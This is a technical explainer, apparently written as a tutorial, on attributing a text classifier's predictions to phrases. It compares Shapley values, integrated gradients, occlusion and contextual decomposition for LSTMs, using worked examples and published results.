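# Attributing a neural text classifier's prediction to phrases and groups of words

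## What a phrase score measures

Phrase attribution techniques explain a single prediction of a neural text classifier by scoring runs of adjacent words, such as "very good". The score expresses how much those words contributed to the network's output. Phrase attribution grew out of word attribution, which scores each word separately and works poorly when words modify one another. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "the movie is fascinating", in which "fascinating" contributes most to the positive label. If "not" is added before it, the phrase "not fascinating" contributes most to the prediction, but word attribution has no score for the phrase as a whole.

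Researchers developed most of the methods between 2016 and 2020, on networks that classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The same need now arises with larger units of text. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives two examples: a single score for all the tokens in a retrieved passage, and a single score for all the instruction lines that a language model receives.

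Every phrase score is based on comparing the classifier's outputs for different inputs. The inputs can be the sentence with and without the phrase, or the phrase alone and an empty input. A score can also be some average of these two comparisons. The choice of comparison can even change whether "very good" counts for or against a positive label.

### The classifier and its output

A text classifier splits its input into words or pieces of words (tokens), turns each into a vector of numbers (an embedding), and computes from the vectors one raw score per class. That raw score is the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_C of C classes into probabilities that sum to one:

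$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

With two classes, positive and negative, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. A difference of 0 gives a 50% probability of positive, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Attribution methods often work on logits because probabilities flatten out near 0% and 100%. Raising the difference from 2 to 3 adds 7 percentage points, while raising it from 0 to 1 adds 23.

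Most of the experiments use one of two kinds of network. One is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the words from left to right and updates two vectors at every step, a cell c and a state h. Three gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1, control the update. The forget gate f scales down the old cell, the input gate i scales a proposed new content g, and the output gate o decides how much of the cell reaches the state, so that c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t and h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each gate depends on the current word and the previous state, so a "not" at the start of a phrase can change how "good" affects the cell several words later. This effect passes through the products in the equations, and contextual decomposition, a phrase-scoring method for LSTMs, works on these products. Multiplying the last state by a weight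 matrix gives the logits.

A transformer processes all positions at once. Every token produces a query, a key and a value vector. The match between one token's query and another's key sets the attention weight, which determines how much the other token's value contributes to the first token's new representation. Each layer has several of these attention "heads" running in parallel, and the layers are stacked. BERT, the transformer in most of these studies, adds a special marker token to the input and computes the logits from the marker's final representation. Attention weights are limited as importance scores because they have no sign, so a weight does not show which class a word favours, as Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) point out in *Beyond Word Importance*. In a preliminary look at selected sentences, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*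 (2025) also found only weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention weights and the joint effects of pairs of words.

### Three recurring datasets

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Richard Socher and colleagues released in 2013, contains movie reviews of 2 to 52 words. People labelled the sentiment of each whole sentence and of every phrase in its parse tree, so researchers can compare a phrase score with a human judgement of the same phrase. SST-2 is the version with two classes. Studies differ in whether they train the classifier on the phrase labels. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky used every constituent of the parse trees as a training input, while in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), Jin, Wei and colleagues kept the phrase labels for evaluation. When the phrase labels are held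 back, a phrase such as "very good" appears in the training data mostly inside longer text.

Classifiers may also be able to do well on SST without using phrases. The LSTM that Murdoch and colleagues trained reached 87.2% accuracy, while a logistic regression based only on which words occur reached 83.2%. The four-point gap is a rough estimate of how much accuracy can be gained on this dataset by combining words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) addresses the same concern with a control on 10,103 held-out examples, which checks whether SST-2 is so lexically simple that methods sensitive to interactions cannot outperform simpler ones.

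Yelp polarity is larger, with 560,000 reviews for training and 38,000 for testing. Reviews average 160 words, and four or five stars count as positive and one or two as negative. TACRED is a relation extraction dataset, in which the classifier reads a sentence that mentions two entities and picks the relation between them, for instance that two people are siblings. Because it has many classes, the output can't be described as "positive minus negative".

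### A classifier reads "not very good"

Suppose we run a sentiment classifier on every subset of the words in "not very good". Let v be the positive logit minus the negative logit. The figures are invented, but they follow a typical pattern in which "very" strengthens "good" and "not" reverses it.

| Words kept | Output v | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
| not | −0.5 | 38% |
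| very | 0 | 50% |
| good | 2 | 88% |
| very good | 3 | 95% |
| not good | −1.5 | 18% |
| not very | −0.5 | 38% |
| not very good | −2 | 12% |

To produce such a table, one must first decide what it means to leave a word out. One can delete it, replace its vector with zeros, put a padding token in its place, or average the output over plausible substitutes. Each option fills the table with different numbers, which affect any scores computed from it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness theorems for methods that split an output into a sum all take the table as given, although the choice of table also matters. Some rows are also strange inputs. Few reviews consist of the words "not very", and the network was not trained to handle such inputs.

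### Scoring single words

The word score that takes the least computation is a gradient, the rate at which a logit changes when the word's embedding moves slightly. An embedding has many coordinates, so the gradient is a vector. To reduce it to a single score, one either takes its length, which loses the sign, or multiplies it coordinate by coordinate with the embedding and adds up the products ("gradient times input"). Gradients fail where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 produced the entire change.

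Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight path from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, and 20 to 300 gradient computations usually suffice. The method's creators suggest a baseline of all-zero embeddings for text. Murdoch and colleagues instead settled on a string of full stops, but only after long experimentation and advice from the creators, and numerical problems still spoiled about 6% of their Yelp samples. *Shapley in Context* (2026) objects that the method needs continuous, differentiable input, which text is not, and that turning words into vectors may not preserve the relations among them.

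Leave-one-out erases a word, runs the network again, and records the change, without using gradients or paths. Li and colleagues measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words got negative scores, meaning that the network did better without them. Many of these were sentiment words whose sentiment was reversed by the context, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". In the worked example, "not" scores −5 because the output is 3 without it and −2 with it, "very" scores −0.5, and "good" scores −1.5. These scores sum to −7, while the actual output is −2, because the method doesn't require the scores to add up to the output.

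*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the classifier with a simple linear function of which words are present. LIME repeatedly drops random words from the input, records the classifier's output for each altered version, and fits the function to those outputs. The fit gives more weight to versions close to the original, and the function uses only a fixed number of words. Its coefficients are the word scores, with a separate fit for each class. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the network is strongly non-linear even near the input. "Not very good" is such a case. An unweighted linear fit to all eight rows gives "not" −2.4, "very" +0.1 and "good" +0.6. It predicts −0.75 for the full phrase, where the classifier returns −2, and 1.6 for "very good", where the classifier returns 3.

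The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Let the words arrive one at a time, credit each with the change in v when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. For n words the average equals

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where N is the set of all n words and S runs over the sets of words that can already be there when word i arrives. Three words have six orders:

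| Order of arrival | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| not, good, very | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| very, not, good | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| very, good, not | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| good, not, very | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| good, very, not | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | **−2.5** | **0** | **0.5** |

The averages add up to −2, the classifier's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, for a fixed table, these are the only additive scores that have this property, give absent words zero, and are consistent (a word's score never falls when a change to the network raises or preserves the word's effect in every context). A sentence of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, over a trillion for 40 words, so practitioners estimate the values from samples. Lundberg and Lee also found the weighting under which LIME's regression returns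 Shapley values. In the example, this weighting makes the regression fit the empty and full rows exactly and gives the other six equal weight, which again produces −2.5, 0 and 0.5. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes both methods, sampling and regression, for text classifiers with masked tokens.

These older methods are still used. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) lists LIME, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values among the standard baselines. In the 2025 comparison on transformers, Shapley values of the input features did consistently well, followed by gradient methods.

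Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Take F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, the variable that sets the minimum, while Shapley values give each variable half. Both sets of scores sum to 1, the change in F from baseline to input, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method over the other is somewhat subjective. Axioms have not settled the choice either. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply new sets of axioms. The two methods disagree here because the variables act jointly, and a method that gives one number per variable has to assign their joint effect to individual variables.

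### Why adding up word scores hides the negation

The obvious way to score a phrase is to add the scores of its words. Murdoch and colleagues did this to get phrase scores from the word-based methods they compared with their own, and *TokenShapley* (2025) still does it to score how much a sentence of context contributes to a language model's answer. For "very good", the word Shapley values sum to 0 + 0.5 = +0.5.

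A second classifier could simply add −2.5 if "not" occurs, 0 for "very" and 0.5 for "good". It returns −2 for the full phrase, like the first, and its word Shapley values are identical, but it does not model negation. It also returns 0.5 for "very good" alone, where the first classifier returns 3. The three word scores are not enough to tell the two classifiers apart, and adding them does not recover the missing information. The zero for "very" is misleading for the same reason. In the first classifier, "very" adds 1 to "good" and subtracts 0.5 from "not good", and these effects happen to cancel when averaged over the six orders.

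Murdoch and colleagues found the pattern in a real LSTM. One Yelp review contains the phrase "used to be my favorite". A logistic regression gives "favorite" a strongly positive coefficient (93rd percentile), but gradients, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and an earlier decomposition method all scored the word as neutral or very negative in the LSTM. Murdoch and colleagues count this as a failure, which seems too harsh for leave-one-out. If the network handles "used to be" correctly, deleting "favorite" may well make the review less negative, and a negative score is then correct. That score is unhelpful only to someone who wants to know whether the network treats "favorite" itself as positive.

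Summing word scores causes less error when negation is rare. Jin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between human labels of SST phrases and the scores GradSHAP gives them on BERT. GradSHAP is an additive method that combines integrated gradients with Shapley values. Scoring each phrase by removing it from the input gave a correlation of 0.41, and scoring it by feeding it in alone gave 0.49. A method can correlate well with human labels over thousands of phrases and still get most of the negated ones wrong.

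### Four scores for "very good"

All of the following use the same classifier, the same sentence and the same table.

| Score of "very good" | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct feed | v(very good) − v(none) = 3 − 0 | +3 |
| Occlusion | v(not very good) − v(not) = −2 − (−0.5) | −1.5 |
| Sum of word Shapley values | 0 + 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Shapley value of the phrase as one player | ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1.5) | +0.75 |

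*Direct feed* gives the network only the phrase. Jin and colleagues, who call it a naive but neglected baseline, implement it in BERT by switching off attention to every token outside the phrase except the marker. They use the network's raw output as the score. The score here also subtracts the output for an empty input, which makes a difference only if that output is not zero. *Occlusion*, the phrase version of leave-one-out, removes or masks the phrase and keeps everything else. Unlike direct feed, it therefore tests the phrase in its full context, which in the example sentence includes a "not".

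The last row treats "very good" as a single player against "not", so there are only two orders of arrival. The phrase scores 3 (the direct-feed score) when it comes first and −1.5 (the occlusion score) when it comes second, for an average of 0.75. "Not" receives −2.75, and the two values again add up to −2. The row above gives the phrase 0.5 instead of 0.75 because it treats "very" and "good" as separate players, which lets "not" arrive between them in two of the six orders. In those two orders, the words of the phrase together score −1.5 and +1.5, and their average of zero lowers the overall figure. A phrase's Shapley value therefore depends on how the sentence is divided into players, including the parts outside the phrase.

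None of the four numbers shows directly that "not" reversed "very good". For that one needs the *interaction*, the effect of two parts together minus the sum of their separate effects:

v(not very good) − v(not) − v(very good) + v(none) = −2 + 0.5 − 3 + 0 = −4.5

The separate scores of "not" and "very good" add up to 2.5, but together the words score −2. The difference of −4.5 comes from their interaction. It equals the occlusion score minus the direct-feed score, −1.5 − 3, so whenever those two scores differ, the phrase is interacting with its surroundings. The one-player Shapley value adds half of the interaction to the phrase's own score of 3, which gives 0.75.

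Interactions also depend on which other words are present. "Very" and "good" have an interaction of +1 without "not". With "not", the interaction is −0.5, because strengthening "good" strengthens the complaint. Longer texts have more combinations of other words, and Shapley interaction indices average over them.

### Which score to use

Direct feed is the best first step for finding out what a network has learned about an expression. It shows that this classifier scores "very good" as positive on its own, and it would reveal a network that scores "sick" as negative even though the reviews use it as a compliment. Its weakness is that the input is unnatural. With an LSTM, direct feed's scores for SST-2 phrases agreed with human labels about as well as those of the best method Jin and colleagues tried (a correlation of 0.56 against 0.57), but with BERT they agreed clearly less well (0.49 against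 0.66).

Occlusion is suited to asking whether the label would have changed without the phrase. An editor deciding what to cut, or an engineer tracing a misclassified review, would want the occlusion score, −1.5. Occlusion can mislead when the text repeats itself. If a review praises the film twice and either passage would be enough to settle the label, deleting one changes little, so both get scores near zero.

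Word Shapley values and their sums are for cases where the parts have to add up to the output, as in a chart that divides a long review's score among its sentences. If the units, such as sentences or retrieved passages, are known beforehand, it is better to make each unit a player in the Shapley calculation than to sum word values afterwards, because each unit is then added or removed as a whole. The resulting scores hold only for that division of the text.

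A reader who suspects negation, sarcasm or a "but" clause needs the interaction score, preferably alongside the direct-feed scores of both parts. An interaction of −4.5 has many possible explanations on its own. Given scores of +3 for "very good" and −0.5 for "not", though, the classifier almost certainly treats "not" as reversing the praise after it, and hardly at all as a negative word in its own right.

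## Scoring a phrase in an LSTM with contextual decomposition

Direct feed and occlusion score a phrase by running the network on an altered text. Contextual decomposition (CD), which Murdoch and colleagues introduced for LSTMs in 2018, uses the original text, so it needs no substitute for missing words. It also needs no retraining. As the network reads the whole sentence, CD splits each internal state into one part due to the phrase and another involving other words. After the last word, it multiplies the phrase's part by the network's output weights to score the phrase for each class.

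CD grew out of cell decomposition, an earlier word-level method by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam that tracks what each word adds to the LSTM's cell and how much of it remains after the later forget gates. Murdoch's dissertation, *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing* (2019), describes how they used these word scores to extract typical phrases and build a simple classifier that searches for them. The classifier reached 76.2% accuracy on SST, compared with 87.3% for the LSTM. Some of its errors came from phrases that are positive on their own but occur in negative reviews. For example, "gets the job done" matched a review that went on to call the film "a sleepy afternoon rental".

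### Splitting the states

At each word x_t, an LSTM computes its three gates and the candidate g_t, the proposed new content for the cell:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(b_f + W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1}) \\
i_t &= \sigma(b_i + W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1}) \\
o_t &= \sigma(b_o + W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1}) \\
g_t &= \tanh(b_g + W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1})
\end{aligned}
$$

These determine the new cell, c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t, and the new state, h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t).

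Each W and V is a weight matrix, and each b is a bias, a constant the network adds regardless of the words. The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. After the last word, T, the logits are Wh_T.

Take a phrase that runs from word q to word r. CD writes both state vectors as sums:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

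The β parts hold what comes from the phrase alone, and the γ parts hold everything that involves another word, even partly. All parts start at zero, and the β parts stay at zero until the phrase begins. CD then needs a rule for carrying the split from one word to the next.

Linear terms are easy to split into a part from the phrase and a part from everything else, because V h_{t−1} = Vβ_{t−1} + Vγ_{t−1}. The sigmoid and tanh are harder to split because applying them to a sum does not give the sum of their values on each part. The products f ⊙ c and i ⊙ g are also harder because they multiply contributions from the phrase by contributions from outside it.

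### Dividing tanh and the sigmoid among their inputs

For the activation functions, CD applies the Shapley calculation to the terms inside the function instead of to the words of the text. With two terms, and so two orders of arrival, the share of y₁ is

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the phrase contributes 1 to the input of a tanh and the other words contribute −2.

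| Order of arrival | Share of the phrase (1) | Share of the rest (−2) |
|---|---|---|
| phrase, rest | tanh(1) = 0.762 | tanh(−1) − tanh(1) = −1.523 |
| rest, phrase | tanh(−1) − tanh(−2) = 0.202 | tanh(−2) = −0.964 |
| **Average** | **0.482** | **−1.244** |

The shares add up to −0.762, which is tanh(−1), the function's output. The share of the rest is below −1, outside tanh's range, but only the total has to fall within that range. Without the −2, the phrase's share would be 0.762, so a CD score depends on the words around the phrase.

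Murdoch and colleagues call this step linearising. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, find the name confusing because the functions L are still non-linear. If the average runs over all orders, the shares are the exact Shapley values of the terms for that one function. The final CD score is still not the phrase's Shapley value for the whole network, because CD divides each function separately and uses its own rule for products.

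A gate can have four terms: the current word, the phrase's part of the previous state, the rest of that state, and the bias. These terms can be ordered in 24 ways, but Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they used only the six orders in which the bias comes first. Putting the bias first also accounts for the sigmoid being 0.5 at zero. The shares can add up to the gate's value only if one of them includes that 0.5, and a bias that comes first can include it by taking σ(b) as its share.

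### Sorting the products

Once every gate is a sum of shares, the products in the cell update expand into many cross-terms. The symbols f^β, f^γ and f^b denote the forget gate's shares from the phrase, the rest and the bias, and i and g are split the same way. The current word's share belongs to the phrase if the word is in it, and to the rest otherwise.

Murdoch and colleagues give a cross-term to the phrase if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other is a bias. Every other cross-term goes to γ, including bias times bias. For the cell, this amounts to

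$$\beta^c_t = (f^\beta_t + f^b_t) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} \;+\; i^\beta_t \odot (g^\beta_t + g^b_t) \;+\; i^b_t \odot g^\beta_t$$

with γ^c_t equal to whatever remains of c_t.

As an example, the rule can be applied to one coordinate of the cell at the word "good" in "not good", with "good" as the phrase. The candidate is the tanh from above, where "good" contributes 1 and "not" contributes −2 through the previous state. The input gate receives 1 from "good" and −1 from "not", and all biases are zero. The gate is then σ(0) = 0.5, with shares of 0.231 for "good", −0.231 for "not" and 0.5 for the bias.

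| Share of the input gate | times 0.482 (candidate, "good") | times −1.244 (candidate, "not") |
|---|---|---|
| "good": 0.231 | 0.111, to β | −0.287, to γ |
| "not": −0.231 | −0.111, to γ | 0.287, to γ |
| bias: 0.5 | 0.241, to β | −0.622, to γ |

The network adds 0.5 × (−0.762) = −0.381 to the cell. CD splits this into +0.352 for "good" and −0.733 for the rest, so "good" gets a positive share even though the step lowers the cell's value. This is how CD can give a positive score to a phrase that the rest of the sentence negates.

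The same rule applies after the phrase has ended, so a phrase can have a high CD score even though the network has discarded most of what it contributed. Suppose β^c is 1 and a later word almost closes the forget gate, leaving it at 0.1, the sum of 0.7 from the bias and −0.6 from the later word. The cell keeps only a tenth of the phrase's content, but CD leaves 0.7 in β^c and puts −0.6 in γ^c because the later word caused the erasure.

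The derivation in the main text of the 2018 paper is a safer basis for an implementation than the general formula in the appendix, which contains apparent misprints. The appendix formula adds the current word's forget-gate share to γ when t > q and t < r, which selects words inside the phrase, but the derivation requires t < q or t > r, which selects words outside it. Murdoch repeats this slip in the dissertation and also omits the product of the phrase's earlier input-gate share with the current word's candidate share. The formula for β^c above follows the main text.

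### From the cell to the score

To get from the cell to the state, CD divides the last tanh between the two parts of the cell and multiplies both shares by the whole output gate:

$$h_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t) + o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t) = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate like the others because they found that doing so did not improve their results. Other words can therefore still influence a phrase's score through this gate. Since the gate is always positive, they can shrink the phrase's part of the state through it but cannot reverse its sign.

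If the output gate in this example is 0.8 and this coordinate of the cell was zero before "good", the tanh shares are 0.300 and −0.663, so β is 0.240 and γ is −0.531. If "good" is the last word and the output weight for this coordinate is 2, "good" contributes 0.48 to the logit and the rest contributes −1.06. These sum to −0.58, the coordinate's actual contribution to the logit.

In a real LSTM, Wβ_T sums such contributions over all coordinates and gives one score per class. With two classes, Murdoch and colleagues displayed the difference between the two scores.

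For any one phrase, Wβ_T + Wγ_T equals the logit exactly, but the scores of different phrases need not add up to it. In the cell example, a second run with "not" as the phrase would give it 0.287 − 0.622 = −0.334. Adding the 0.352 for "good" gives 0.018, while the network writes −0.381 to the cell. The difference of −0.399 is the sum of the two products that involve both "good" and "not", which both runs assign to γ. Scoring "not good" as a whole takes a third run. Every phrase needs its own pass through the text, so scoring all 820 spans of adjacent words in a 40-word review takes 820 passes.

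### The 2018 experiments

Murdoch and colleagues compared CD with gradient times input, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and cell decomposition on SST and Yelp. For Yelp, they used a random subset of texts of at most 40 words. They began with single words, calculating the Pearson correlation between the words' scores from the LSTM and their coefficients in a logistic regression, across all words in the validation data.

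| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |

CD came first on SST, slightly ahead of integrated gradients, and second on Yelp, behind cell decomposition. These figures are weak evidence of faithfulness. Arras, Osman and colleagues object in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) that a logistic regression on word counts ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. If the LSTM does, a faithful word score should differ from the regression coefficient. The test can still detect a method whose scores are mostly noise, and CD passes it.

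The phrase tests are closer to CD's purpose. In "used to be my favorite", where the older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or very negative, CD gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Murdoch and colleagues then searched Yelp for similar cases, taking phrases of up to five words that had an absolute score above 1.5 in an n-gram regression (a regression on short word sequences) and contained a part with a strong score in the opposite direction. The older methods gave positive and negative parts nearly the same distribution of scores. CD separated the two distributions clearly, though the paper shows this only in plots.

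For longer phrases they did report a statistic. They selected SST reviews in which a passage one third to two thirds the length of the review has a human label opposite to that of the whole review. One such review says that Robin Tunney is easy to love, then complains about her choice of films. They argued that a good scoring method should give positive passages mostly positive scores and negative passages mostly negative ones. They measured the separation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores. It is 0 when positive passages score no higher than negative ones and 1 when the two groups' scores do not overlap.

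| Method | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|
| CD | 0.74 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition | 0 |

Integrated gradients scored 87% of the positive passages as negative.

The human labels in this test describe each phrase without regard to the rest of the sentence, as Arras and colleagues also point out, so the test favours scores that do the same. A method that correctly measures what a phrase does inside a negative review can therefore do badly. For example, the occlusion score of "very good" in "not very good" is −1.5, which this test would count as wrong. Murdoch and colleagues did not include direct feed, the obvious competitor. This omission matters more than CD's lead over the gradient, because direct feed later came close to the best method on an LSTM in the comparison by Jin and colleagues.

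The negation experiment is more informative, because it asks about an interaction. Murdoch and colleagues searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with a negation such as "not", "never" or "lacks", followed by a part with a clear sentiment. For each one they computed

negation score = CD(whole phrase) − CD(negation word) − CD(negated part)

In the single-coordinate example, this recovers the −0.399 that neither word received (−0.381 + 0.334 − 0.352). Phrases such as "isn't a bad film" got positive negation scores and phrases such as "isn't very interesting" got negative ones, with a clear gap between the two groups. Both groups lay at the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions in short phrases. With leave-one-out, the only other method in the comparison that can produce interaction scores, the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero. This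 is good evidence that this LSTM handles negation through an interaction rather than simply treating "not" as a negative word.

Since β_T is a vector, it can also represent the phrase. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over the data and looked for nearest neighbours. The interaction in "not entertaining" was close to those in "not funny" and "not engaging", and "not bad" was close to "never dull" and "never fails". They present these examples as anecdotal.

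### A task with known answers

Nobody knows the correct CD score of a phrase in a film review, so Arras and colleagues built a task in which the correct scores are known. They trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit on sequences of numbers, each placed in one of two input channels. The first channel contains the two relevant numbers, n_a and then n_b, and the network has to ignore the numbers in the second. Some networks had to output the sum n_a + n_b and others the difference n_a − n_b. A good method should give each number in the sum task a score that rises with the number, while in the difference task the score of n_b should fall as n_b rises. Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks per task and measured the correlations between numbers and scores on 2,500 test sequences.

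CD was almost perfect on addition, with both correlations above 0.999, but it failed on subtraction. Its subtraction scores had an average correlation of −0.26 with n_a, where +1 would be correct, and −0.50 with n_b, where −1 would be correct. About half of the total score went to positions that carry no relevant number.

Gradient times input and a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both reached 0.98 and −0.99 on the same networks. LRP methods start from the output and pass the score backwards through the network. Where a gate multiplies content, the variant passes the whole score to the content and none to the gate.

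Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates are saturated, meaning that they operate where the sigmoid is nearly flat, and that CD divides the sigmoid inaccurately there. The rule for products may also contribute. To subtract, the network has to process the second number differently because it follows the first, and CD puts products that come from such interactions between positions in γ.

The failure is worrying for sentiment because negation also depends on the preceding words. It is still unknown how far the failure carries over to an LSTM with 168 hidden units, like the one Murdoch and colleagues used for SST.

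CD did much better in a second test by the same group, on SST with five sentiment classes. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words from correctly classified sentences, in order of their scores, and measured the loss of accuracy. On a scale where deleting random words gives 0 and deleting words by occlusion score gives 100, CD reached 92, the LRP variant 97, and gradient times input 66. When they deleted the lowest-scoring words from misclassified sentences to try to correct the label, CD reached only 36 and the LRP variant 49. Both tests use the scores of single words, so neither checks the phrase scores directly.

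Anyone who reuses the original code should also check where it ends a phrase. Arras and colleagues changed one line so that the stop position falls outside the phrase, which consistently improved CD's results in their experiments.

### Choosing which interactions belong to the phrase

Murdoch and colleagues chose the rule for products, but other rules are possible. Generalised CD, by Jumelet and colleagues, lets the analyst choose which cross-terms to assign to the phrase. It merges the current word with the phrase or the rest before dividing the gates, which leaves 15 kinds of cross-term in the cell update. The original rule assigns five of them to the phrase.

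In their main setting, Jumelet and colleagues assign two more kinds of term to the phrase. The first is the product of content from the phrase and a gate share from other words, a choice inspired by the LRP rule for gates. The second is the product of two biases, which goes to the phrase only while the network is reading it. The product of other words' content and the phrase's gate share stays in γ. They also split the output gate.

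They justify the change with verb agreement. In "the boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends on "boys", but the words in between determine when the network has to use that information. The original rule discards the phrase's information as soon as another word's contribution to a gate multiplies it.

Jumelet and colleagues also object to putting the bias first in every order, because the bias's share then no longer depends on the size of the other terms. For example, if a tanh receives 2 from a phrase and 1 from the bias, putting the bias first gives the bias 0.762 and the phrase 0.233. Averaging over both orders gives the bias 0.396 and the phrase 0.599. They therefore use all orders.

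Their experiments used a two-layer LSTM language model, which predicts the next word instead of a sentiment. They checked whether the correct verb form scored higher than the wrong one, with scores from either the full model or only part of its decomposition. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when the subject and an intervening noun differ in number.

| Parts that count | Singular subject, plural noun between | Plural subject, singular noun between |
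|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.2 | 92.0 |
| Subject, main setting | 90.3 | 100 |
| Biases, without any word's own input | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Subject, no products with biases | 60.5 | 100 |
| Subject, no products with biases, bias first in every order | 14.3 | 82.7 |

The biases alone almost always favor the singular verb. The model defaults to the singular and predicts a plural only when the subject provides evidence for it. Frequency does not explain this, since the plural forms of these verbs were over five times as common in the training text.

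Jumelet and colleagues found a similar default for pronouns. The biases alone always gave "he" a higher score than "she" in sentences about people whose gender was stated. When both people in a sentence had stereotypically female jobs, the full model still scored "he" higher in 84.6% of cases.

The table also shows that, for the same model and sentences, the singular subject supports the correct verb in 90.3%, 60.5% or 14.3% of cases, depending on the analyst's choices. Jumelet and colleagues noticed the effect of the ordering only after peer review, and report that it changed the numbers but not their conclusions. A phrase score from generalised CD is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states which products they counted and how they included the biases in the orderings.

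### REAT, an additive alternative

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, avoid the cross-terms altogether. Their method, REAT, rests on the observation that many recurrent networks keep part of the old state and add something new:

$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde{h}_t$$

The vector α_t gives the fraction of each coordinate that survives. REAT credits word t with everything new at step t, reduced by all later forgetting. For a phrase from word q to word r, the score for class c is

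$$S = W_c\Big[\Big(h_r - \prod_{j=q}^{r}\alpha_j \odot h_{q-1}\Big) \odot \prod_{k=r+1}^{T}\alpha_k\Big]$$

The bracket on the left is what the network added while reading the phrase, and the product on the right is the fraction of it that remains at the end of the text. The update is exact for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is simpler than the LSTM and has a single state vector. For an LSTM, Du and colleagues approximate it with α_t = f_t ⊙ o_t / o_{t−1}, which ignores the tanh between the cell state and the hidden state. Their method scores all phrases in one pass through the text, whereas CD needs a separate pass for each phrase.

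In the example "not very good", an LSTM reading from left to right outputs −0.5 after "not", −0.5 after "not very" and −2 after the whole phrase. Suppose it keeps all of its state when it reads "very" and half when it reads "good". REAT then gives "not" a score of −0.25, "very" 0 and "good" −2 + 0.25 = −1.75. These scores add up to the final output of −2, and the phrase "very good" gets −1.75.

A REAT phrase score is always the sum of its word scores, because the intermediate states cancel in the formula. Murdoch and colleagues' negation score, which is the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts, would therefore be zero for every phrase. REAT's word scores do reflect earlier words, which is why "good" has a negative score here, but REAT cannot separate the sentiment of "good" from the effect of the "not" before it.

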